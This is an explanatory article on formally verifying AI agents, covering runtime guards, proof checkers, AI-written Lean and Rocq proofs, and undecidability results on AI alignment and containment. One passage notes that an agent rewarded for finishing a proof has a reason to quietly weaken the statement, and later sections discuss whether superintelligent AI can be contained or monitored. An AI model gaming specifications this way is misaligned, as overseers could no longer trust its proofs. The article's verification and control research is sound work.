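# Formal Verification of AI Behaviour and Self-Modification

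## What a formal proof says, and what conduct adds

Formal verification means proving, in a language precise enough for a computer to check, that a system meets a stated requirement. Researchers developed it for mathematics and conventional software, and now also apply it to AI agents. These are programs, usually built around a large language model, that send messages, move money and edit files. In some experiments they also edit their own code. A proof about such an agent is a piece of mathematics, and its value depends on how well the mathematics matches what the agent does. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing that match.

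### Believing a proof without believing its author

A formal system consists of a grammar for statements, a list of axioms, and rules for getting new statements from old ones. A formal statement is a sentence of that grammar in which every term has a definition. To make "The shop never refunds too much" formal, somebody could write it as "In every state, refunded ≤ paid" and define the states and the two quantities. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A typical rule allows B to follow from A and "if A then B". A program can check that step just by comparing the shapes of the three lines.

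A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The result does not depend on how long the proof took to find, or on whether the finder was careless, dishonest or a language model making guesses. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes one way to secure this independence. The software that helped to find the proof stores it in full, down to the smallest logical step, so that a separate program can check it again later.

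De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected in 1979 that an ordinary theorem gains credibility gradually, as mathematicians read and use it, while people can only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack answered in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) that readers can recheck the proof with a checker of their own that is short enough to read and understand. The checker needs to be short because reading a long one can take more work than reading the proofs. Pollack passes on J Moore's remark that this was true for a long time of the early prover NQTHM, whose code was longer than all the proofs it had checked.

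Pollack also splits the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions. The first is whether the file is really a derivation in the formal system, which a machine can check. The second is whether the formal statement means what its author claims in ordinary words. Human readers have to judge this, because the author's claim is informal. They need to read only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, not the whole proof. This is easy for a theorem about whole numbers, but much harder for a claim about an agent's conduct, because the definitions then include a description of the agent's surroundings.

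A proof's trusted base is everything the proof relies on: the checker, the axioms, the formal requirement, any description of the surroundings, and the hardware. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proofs about machine-language programs in which the logic, the definition of safety and the checker total fewer than 2,700 lines of code. Even small programs can have bugs, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports one that threatened the soundness of the checker for Lean, a widely used proof language. The bug was found while verifying parts of the checker and has since been fixed. The Lean Kernel Arena compares independent Lean checkers on the same tests, including some that a correct checker must reject. Pollack worried less about hardware because different machines are unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas a bug in the checker is present on every machine that runs it.

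### A refund agent

For example, an agent might handle refunds for an online shop where a customer has paid 80 dollars for an order. The state consists of the two numbers in the shop's database for that order, paid = 80 and refunded = 0. At each step the agent looks something up, writes a reply, or requests a refund of x dollars.

The agent's policy is the rule, program or trained network that maps what it has observed to what it does next. (The shop's refund policy is a different thing, called "the shop's rules" here.) Running the policy produces a trace, the sequence of states and actions. A specification is a formal statement of which traces or outputs are acceptable. A world model is a formal description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. In this example it is small: a refund of x raises "refunded" by x, and nothing else changes either number. *Towards Guaranteed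 Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes equipping AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, explains why a world model is needed. Without one, a verifier can relate inputs only to outputs, but people usually care about outcomes. Here the output is the request "refund 50", and the outcome is that the customer has 50 of the 80 dollars back.

Between the agent and the payment system sits a runtime guard, a program outside the model that checks each proposed action against a formal rule before it takes effect. The rule for refunds takes the form of a contract in the style of the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A precondition must hold before the action, and a postcondition must hold once the action has finished:

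**{ x > 0 and refunded + x ≤ paid }** refund(x) **{ refunded′ = refunded + x and paid′ = paid }**

The primes mark values after the action. The condition x > 0 is needed because a "refund" of minus 50 dollars would lower the running total and allow more refunds later.

The shop wants to know that total refunds never exceed the amount paid. This property is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. At the start, refunded is 0 and paid is 80, so refunded ≤ paid. Now suppose the inequality holds after n steps. If the next step is a look-up, a reply or a blocked refund, neither number changes, so the inequality still holds. If the guard allows refund(x), the precondition ensures that refunded + x ≤ paid, and by the postcondition refunded + x is the new total refunded. The inequality therefore holds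 after every step, and so in every state of every trace.

| Request | Refunded before | Check | Result | Refunded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | 0 | 0 + 50 = 50 ≤ 80 | passes | 50 |
| 40 dollars | 50 | 50 + 40 = 90 > 80 | blocked | 50 |

A cap of 80 dollars on each refund would have allowed both refunds. The guard needs the running total, so the specification has to refer to states. A request for 30 dollars would still pass, and a guard could propose it, though arithmetic can't determine whether a customer who asked for 40 would accept 30. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with rules in Lean and a search for nearby permitted actions. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100, the search can cut a proposed spend of 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

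The proof does not refer to the agent's policy, so the result holds for a ten-line script and for a network with billions of parameters, even if a malicious message has taken over the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves a general version. There, the agent attaches a proof to each tool call (a structured request to an outside program), showing that the agreed constraints hold in every state the call could lead to according to its model. Induction over the calls then shows that the constraints hold at every instant, whatever the agent asks for.

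Such an induction requires each step to start in exactly the state where the previous one ended. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, puts Hoare-style contracts on agent actions and makes this a requirement. It is easy to violate in practice. If two requests for 50 dollars arrive together and the guard checks each against a total of 0, both pass and 100 dollars leave the shop. Sankar and colleagues' guard records a reservation before a call runs, so an agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is still unknown.

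### Safety, liveness, and what a verifier can promise

The refund invariant is a safety property, the easier of two classes. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Informally, nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. If refunds ever exceed the payment, there is a first state in which they do, and nothing afterwards removes it from the trace. "Every customer to whom the shop owes a refund eventually gets it" is a liveness property, because however long a customer has waited, the refund could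 still come later.

A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. A guard that blocked every refund would maintain the invariant. The Hoare contract has the same weakness, since it constrains only refunds that finish. If the payment provider never responds, the agent still satisfies the contract even though the customer hasn't received the refund.

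Alpern and Schneider proved in the same paper that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The two parts call for different proofs, and *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) made precise the link between the type of property and the type of proof. A safety proof needs an invariant. A liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, in which the prover finds a quantity that shrinks as the program makes progress and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of steps left before payment. For the refund agent, that means proving that the policy, which may be a neural network, will take the next step, and a guard that only blocks actions cannot ensure that it does.

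One way around this is to set a deadline. "The shop pays within 14 days" is a safety property if the state includes the date, because a failure to pay can be observed after day 14. Ciliberto and colleagues use deadlines in their contracts. When time runs short, the enforcing system closes the contract and refunds the money it holds, without waiting for the agent.

(In AI research "safety" usually has a wider sense. Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, use it for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, whichever of the two classes they fall into.)

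A verifier is sound if it never approves something that violates the specification, and complete if it approves everything that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The refund guard is both sound and complete with respect to its precondition, because the precondition consists of two comparisons of numbers, which a program can always carry out. Sankar and colleagues prove the same for a guard with a richer rule language, which includes rules about what happened earlier in a conversation. Their guard permits a call exactly when the formal rules do.

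Ciliberto and colleagues settle for soundness. To see why, suppose the shop counts fees towards the 80-dollar limit, and the payment provider may charge up to 5 dollars per refund. With 50 dollars already spent, a refund of 28 could bring the total to 83, so the system must refuse it, even though the fee might have been only 1 dollar and the total 79. A refusal here means that no proof covers every case the model allows, not that the action would have done harm.

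When a proof is not feasible, testing can supply a statistical certificate, evidence that a claim holds with a stated error probability under a stated sampling model. For example, testing might show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one refund conversation in a thousand goes wrong, if future customers resemble those in the test. This is useful but weaker than the invariant, which needs no assumption about who the customers are.

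### What the proof left out

Suppose a member of staff returns 50 dollars to the customer through the bank's own website and forgets to enter it in the database, which still has refunded = 0. The agent requests 80 dollars, the guard approves, and the customer ends up with 130. The theorem still holds, because it is only about the two numbers in the database. Ciliberto and colleagues call the missing condition fidelity, meaning that the record must remain a valid description of the world as the agent and everyone else act. The guarantee from Sankar and colleagues similarly requires that the guard's observations are faithful and that every consequential call passes through the guard. For a spending limit, it is enough that the record never underestimates the amount refunded, so a shop that enters each refund before sending the money is safer than one that enters it afterwards. Somebody still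 has to establish that the bank, the staff and the software meet the fidelity condition, because the proof checker cannot.

A refund can satisfy refunded ≤ paid even when the recipient isn't entitled to it, as when a customer gets a full refund but keeps the goods, or a thief uses the customer's password to get one. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a work on automated judges of agent behaviour, must follow eight rules, including verifying the customer's identity, confirming eligibility before moving any money, and refunding exactly the authorised amount. To guard against diverted payments, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) makes it a precondition that the money goes to the original payment method or a gift card.

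Rules like these fit easily into the precondition, and a shop should put them there. But each rule relies on a database entry, such as "eligible = yes", and someone or something has to make that judgement. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, and agree in advance to accept its verdict. In their travel-booking example, the proof establishes that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, but not that the family will like it. They call this second condition adequacy, which requires that the parties would accept any world that a compliant record truthfully describes. Koomullil similarly aims only to verify that outputs meet a stated specification, because verifying their correctness about external reality would require formalizing the world.

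The proof also doesn't cover later versions of the code, and even the current program may differ from the one in the proof. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a refund agent governed by a specification in Rocq, another proof language. Its developers compared the specification with the running software on more than 70,000 random inputs and found no disagreement, but only after an early mismatch that ordinary unit tests had missed. The rules can also change. When the developers replayed the agent's requests with the refund limit raised from 500 to 1,000 dollars, 89 of the 312 requests that the old rules had blocked would have gone through.

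An agent that can rewrite itself makes this worse, because the induction no longer covers every possible step. The proof covered look-ups, replies, blocked refunds and permitted refunds, but not the agent replacing its own code or the guard's. To cover that case, someone must show that the successor, the agent that results from the change, still keeps refunded ≤ paid and will accept further changes only on the same terms. The procedure that makes this decision is called a gate. It always halts, and it either accepts or rejects the proposed modification. Ordinary training raises a related difficulty. The refund theorem still holds after retraining because it doesn't refer to the policy, but any theorem about the policy itself, such as a guarantee that it pays what the shop owes, must be proved again or derived from how the training works.

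Three questions follow. The first is whether people can write down an agent's behaviour as a formal object and check both of Pollack's halves, the proof about the object and what the object means. The second is whether they can do the same for learning, where the object is a procedure that turns data into a policy nobody has seen yet. The third is whether they can do it for self-modification, where the statement covers every successor the gate might let through, including those whose own gates differ from the original.

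## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics and compiled code

A theorem about whole numbers needs no model of the world, so its trusted base is little more than the checker, the axioms and the statement. A theorem about compiled software also needs a description of the processor and the operating system. By late 2026 AI systems were writing very long proofs of both kinds, and verifying an agent's conduct would require extending these methods.

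### Theorems checked in Lean

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles spent a year repairing. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written out a simplified version of Wiles's proof in Lean in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents worked from a shared graph of statements, which showed them what to prove next. People's mathematical help was limited to occasional instructions, such as a request to finish one sub-theorem soon. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

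Nobody needs to read those 13 million lines. About 7 per cent of them, excluding boilerplate, are left over from failed attempts and do no harm. Three checks matter: Lean accepts the file, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison program matched the theorem's statement with Mathlib's. The last check addresses Pollack's question about meaning, and it was easy here because people had already written and vetted Mathlib's version.

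Rechecking still takes some hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such announcements, describes an attempt to compile the proof that ran out of memory. The writer, a mathematician, declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Smaller projects need much less. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a classic result in number theory, in three days.

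In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. According to Xena, the release contained 722 papers, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A checker would catch a sign error in a proof, so such errors should be more common in papers without Lean code, but three papers are weak evidence of this. Three papers picked at random from the release would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

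### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Xena gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles the statement, because a false statement can be grammatical. People tend to discover this kind of mistake, since every attempt to prove the statement will fail.

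A formalization mistake is worse when it makes a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. The input was a deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ.) A language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean made x a natural number. The hypothesis is then impossible, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so no natural number gives 5. An implication with an impossible hypothesis is true whatever its conclusion, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51 or any other number.

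Every specialised translator tested on the benchmark made errors like this, and the ones best at translating correct statements made the most. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5 per cent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 per cent. On those figures, about a third of the translations that compiled meant something other than the original.

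A formal statement can also be accurate but cover less than the paper does. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of the papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture.

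Reading a theorem's statement may itself take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups says that every finite simple group (a basic building block of symmetry) belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of this in 2026. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, from which it imports more than 250,000 lines. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and considered the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

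That is decent evidence, but only that the definitions leave no group off the list. If one had been left off, the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected every proof. If a definition lets in groups that don't belong, the theorem becomes weaker but remains provable, and only a reader who knows the subject would notice.

Problems like these help explain why some of the people who know Lean best want to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI and sympathetic to the goal in their title, but they object to calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think a poorly run effort is more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

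### What software proofs used to cost

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) of about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the code behaves exactly as specified for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. According to the project's own retrospective, cited by Langley (2026) in *We have proof automation now*, the engineers spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation.

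CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code and comes with a proof that the translation is correct. The proof shows that each construct of the language is translated correctly, then extends this to whole programs by induction on their structure, much as the refund proof used induction on the length of the trace. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Verification took so much work that hardly anyone did it for ordinary software.

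Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to make machine-checked proofs cheaper, since the checker rejects any invalid proofs they write. Langley is also hopeful, but notes that people have to adapt proofs when the code changes and that a complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory.

### From fuzz test to theorem

Programmers often test a library by fuzzing, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that passes a string of bytes to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude converted fuzz tests into theorems and proved them.

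A fuzz test shows only whether the program crashes on the inputs tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem establishes that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program may use, and an assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expected to hold. Testing could never cover every such input, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ inputs of exactly 100 bytes alone. Starting from existing tests also saved the researchers most of the work of deciding what to prove, because each test already contained a requirement that programmers had found worth checking.

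Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose proof-checking kernel accepted them for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Anthropic says the work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its headline, and a Russian-language report, *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО*, puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. These figures are roughly consistent, since 180 million lines over 239 entry points averages about 750,000 each. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the same project, which would be consistent with the other figures only if that total includes something more, such as discarded attempts.

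The work also found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, hundreds of them according to the Russian report. Proof attempts naturally expose bugs, because nobody can prove that a program never crashes if some input crashes it. Claude patched bugs it found along the way, so some of the theorems are about repaired code rather than the version people had installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets it could not prove. The figure of 239 therefore counts only successes and doesn't show how many attempts failed.

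The conditions of the theorem are unusually explicit, which makes it a good one for practising how to read a proof's scope. Each condition leaves something out:

| Condition in the theorem | Example of a case outside it |
|---|---|
| The program is a compiled binary for RISC-V, an open processor design | The same source code compiled for an x86 laptop |
| Linux behaves as in the model | A system call with a result that the model doesn't allow |
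| The binary is static, so it contains all the library code it uses | A program that loads a library while it runs |
| The program has a single thread | Two threads that change the same memory at once |
| The memory budget is fixed | A machine that gives the program a different amount |
| The input is under 64 MB | A 70 MB file |
| Execution starts at one of the 239 entry points | A library function that none of those tests reaches |
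| The program exits normally, without the listed errors | A normal exit with the wrong answer |

Most of these gaps are modest. If a library never crashes when compiled for RISC-V, that is a good reason to expect the same on a laptop, although it is no longer a theorem. The gap in the last row matters more, because a program that reported every file as empty would satisfy the specification, just as a guard that blocked every refund would keep refunds below the amount paid. The few weeks that Anthropic and Theorem spent are also not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, because the seL4 proof establishes what the code does, while the newer proofs only rule out certain errors.

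### Proving things about the program that runs

Anthropic and Theorem worked on compiled code, and other groups have made the same choice. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler and everything else between the source and the processor work correctly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a case where that assumption failed. Fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, revealed a buffer overflow, which is a write past the end of a block of memory. The bug was in the Lean runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need to run, and the proof had assumed that code was correct. A proof about the finished binary would have had to cover the runtime too.

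Until recently, it was hard to work at this level on common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof of how a Linux process behaves while it executes a complete 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library. The project's researchers believe it is the first public proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, but many more deployed machines use it.

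*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, verifies the library behind the Signal messaging protocol as machine code for 64-bit ARM processors. It proves much more than the absence of crashes, including authentication and forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages). The paper describes these as the first proofs to connect protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

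Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics (a formal account of what each instruction does). A sceptic would have to read one line in 250. But 26,000 lines is three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel, and a mistake in them would undermine the guarantee however good the proofs are. People therefore guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the prover agents ran on their own. The system accepted a proof only if it matched the specification people had approved.

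### An agent toolkit, and the objection to it

In September 2026 these methods reached software for running AI agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, announced that a couple of short prompts had produced 16 bug fixes for the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. He had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the toolkit's code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. Some of the fixes were for race conditions, errors that depend on which of two simultaneous events finishes first, as with the two refund requests that arrived together. This work covers the ordinary code around a model, not what the model decides to do.

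Tolmach and Klaus replied that the bugs are real and finding them is good news, but that such a run doesn't show the code to be correct. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, though their argument doesn't depend on it. When a language model reads a program and writes a Lean version, the theorem is about the Lean version. The proof can succeed even if the model left out an error path or wrongly assumed that one function never calls back into another.

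Examples suggest that formal models often pass their checks without matching the code they are meant to describe. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code in Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, such formalisations scored close to 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on conformance to the real code. A specification can also fail because its conclusion is too weak to be useful or because nothing satisfies its hypothesis. An agent whose reward depends on finishing the proof has a reason to weaken the statement.

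None of this counts against the 16 fixes, because somebody can easily confirm a suspected bug by running the real program and watching it fail. But a finished proof supports a claim about the real program only if the model is faithful. The best remedy, according to Tolmach and Klaus, is a mechanical translator, ideally a verified one, based on a precise definition of the programming language. It takes less work to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, as the developers of the refund agent in Rocq did.

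*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 5.5 copied the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line. Each copy had to agree with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before any attempt at a proof, and a second agent then reviewed the work. The testing was necessary because Python has no precise written definition. The manual barely covers unusual cases, and in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language. By November 2026 the project had 613,318 lines of Lean, which covered 16 per cent of CPython. It had also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

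Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. The work on Signal and CPython supports this, since in both projects the effort that automation did not remove went into writing the statement to be proved and making sure it matched the real system. Even so, code is the easy case. A processor has a finite list of instructions, and its maker documents the effect of each one. Where documentation is incomplete, as it is for Python, anyone can run the program and see what happens. The refund agent's guard, database and toolkit are all code of this sort. Whether a customer was entitled to a refund is harder to specify, because no manual defines the answer and there is no reference program to test a definition against.

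## What no algorithm can decide about programs and their modifications

Each proof described so far concerns a program that somebody chose to verify. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that nobody can build a general verifier, one that takes the code of any agent, always halts, and correctly answers whether the agent is safe. Researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters for AI, and in 2026 some of them extended the argument to agents that modify themselves.

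### Rice's theorem

A program computes a function from inputs to outputs. The function may be partial, which means that on some inputs the program runs forever and produces nothing. Rice's theorem is about properties of the function, not of the program's text. "Never requests a refund above 80 dollars" is such a property, while "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has a given non-trivial property.

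The proof relies on an older result by Alan Turing, that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program eventually halts. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops for ever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly when the algorithm's answer is that it doesn't, so the algorithm is wrong about D.

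Now suppose a verifier could decide whether any program is safe, in the sense that it never requests a refund above 80 dollars. Take any program p and input w, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate p on w, without passing on anything that p outputs.
2. If the simulation ends, request a refund of 1,000 dollars.

The new program is unsafe exactly when p halts on w, so the verifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the argument for an arbitrary property. A program that never outputs anything either has the property or lacks it. The proof takes a program q for which the opposite is true and replaces step 2 with "run q on the actual input". The new program then behaves like q if p halts on w and like the silent program if it doesn't, so a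 verifier for the property would again solve the halting problem.

The theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program. It doesn't identify a particular agent whose safety nobody can prove, and it is consistent with all the software proofs in the previous section. A verifier can still be sound, provided that it sometimes rejects a safe program. Finding unsafe programs is easier than confirming safe ones. A search that runs a program on more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually find a refund above 80 dollars if the program can issue one, but will never end if it can't.

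### The dispute over its reach

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their argument resembles the refund proof, but with harm to humans in place of the refund. The Max Planck Society publicised the result as *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a title that claims much more than the theorem proves. The theorem rules out only a single algorithm that determines for every AI whether it would do harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk, likewise says that the argument doesn't preclude work on making future systems safe.

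Considering a single agent instead of all programs doesn't always make the question decidable. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would include a program that can run every other program. Many present-day agents already run code that users send them. For such an agent, no algorithm can decide which messages lead to harm, because a message may contain any program. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But even an agent with undecidable behaviour can have properties that are easy to prove. If it can move money only through the refund guard, refunds never exceed payments, whatever code it runs.

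Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to many of the traits people want from AI. The theorem covers only traits that depend entirely on which outputs follow which inputs. Speed isn't one of them, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. In Fox's example, a self-driving bus carrying schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car. Fox argues that a program that always deliberates too long isn't moral, even if its eventual answers are right. Containment may also depend on more than outputs. A program could write a secret into its memory, where anyone watching would see it, then erase it and give a harmless answer.

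This is a valid objection to the use of Rice's theorem, but it doesn't get us much closer to a verifier. As Fox acknowledges, it leaves open whether these traits are decidable, and some traits outside the theorem are undecidable too. "Safe, with an even number of lines" is an example. If an algorithm could decide this trait, we could use it to decide safety by first adding a blank line to any program with an odd number of lines.

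A speed requirement doesn't help either if messages can be arbitrarily long. Given p and w, we can write a program that receives a message of n characters, simulates p on w for n steps, and requests a refund of 1,000 dollars if p has halted by then, or replies "hello" if it hasn't. This program answers every message promptly. If p halts after 5,000 steps, a message of 5,000 characters triggers the refund, and if p never halts, no message does. So no algorithm can decide safety for all fast programs.

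### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose to build systems that are verifiable by design. Developers would start from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property, and combine them only through operations that preserve it. This can produce infinitely many systems, all of which have the property. The property is again an invariant, but the induction runs over the steps of construction instead of the steps of a trace.

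Their other requirement is that the system must always halt. An ordinary neural network without loops does, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, alignment with a "judge function", a program that approves or disapproves each output, is decidable, because somebody could run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. A language model inside an agent loop may never stop, but a step counter that ends the loop guarantees that it halts. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), claims that if halting is decidable, other properties are too. The program that replies "hello" is a counterexample, since it always halts. The claim is correct if the inputs also have a maximum length.

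A decidable check can still be infeasible. The earlier version suggests keeping the number of cases closer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2^1,000,000, but at a billion checks a second even 2⁸⁰ would take 38 million years. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge examines each output as the system runs, and if it disapproves, the system returns a fallback that the judge is known to approve. This is a more general form of the refund guard, and it doesn't require enumerating the cases. They say the hard part is defining the judge.

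Gumbau Mezquita replies that assuming finiteness shifts the undecidability elsewhere without removing it, and cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns first-order sentences, which are statements built from "for every", "there exists" and relations between objects. For example, "Every refund has an order" is a first-order sentence that may be true or false in a shop's database, which is a finite structure. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures. His proof describes a complete run of a Turing machine as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A first-order sentence can state that the grid starts correctly, that each row follows from the one before, and that the machine halts. Some finite grid satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts,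 so the sentence's negation holds in all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts.

A verifier can therefore check a rule on one computer of a given size, but no verifier can decide every rule for computers of all sizes. Melo and colleagues need only the check for a given size, because they fix the limits in advance. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a method that decides every sentence, but it does not rule out a proof of a particular one. For instance, the induction in the refund example works for a database of any size.

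### Impossible or merely expensive

With fixed limits on inputs, memory and running time, every question about a program's behaviour is decidable, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions by Gumbau Mezquita's figure, so a program could in principle work backwards from the final positions to find the right move in every other position, but no computer could finish. Papers on AI safety often call results about the amount of computation needed "impossibility" results, which makes them easy to confuse with Rice's theorem.

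Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context and limited numerical precision, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them. What applies is that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. Verifiers can have any two of the three qualities:

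| Given up | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An exact solver for small networks | In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially |
| Completeness | A method that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a limited region | It can fail to certify a safe network |
| Soundness | A score with a pass mark | It can approve an unsafe network |

Giving up soundness in a controlled way, with a known error probability, leads to statistical certificates.

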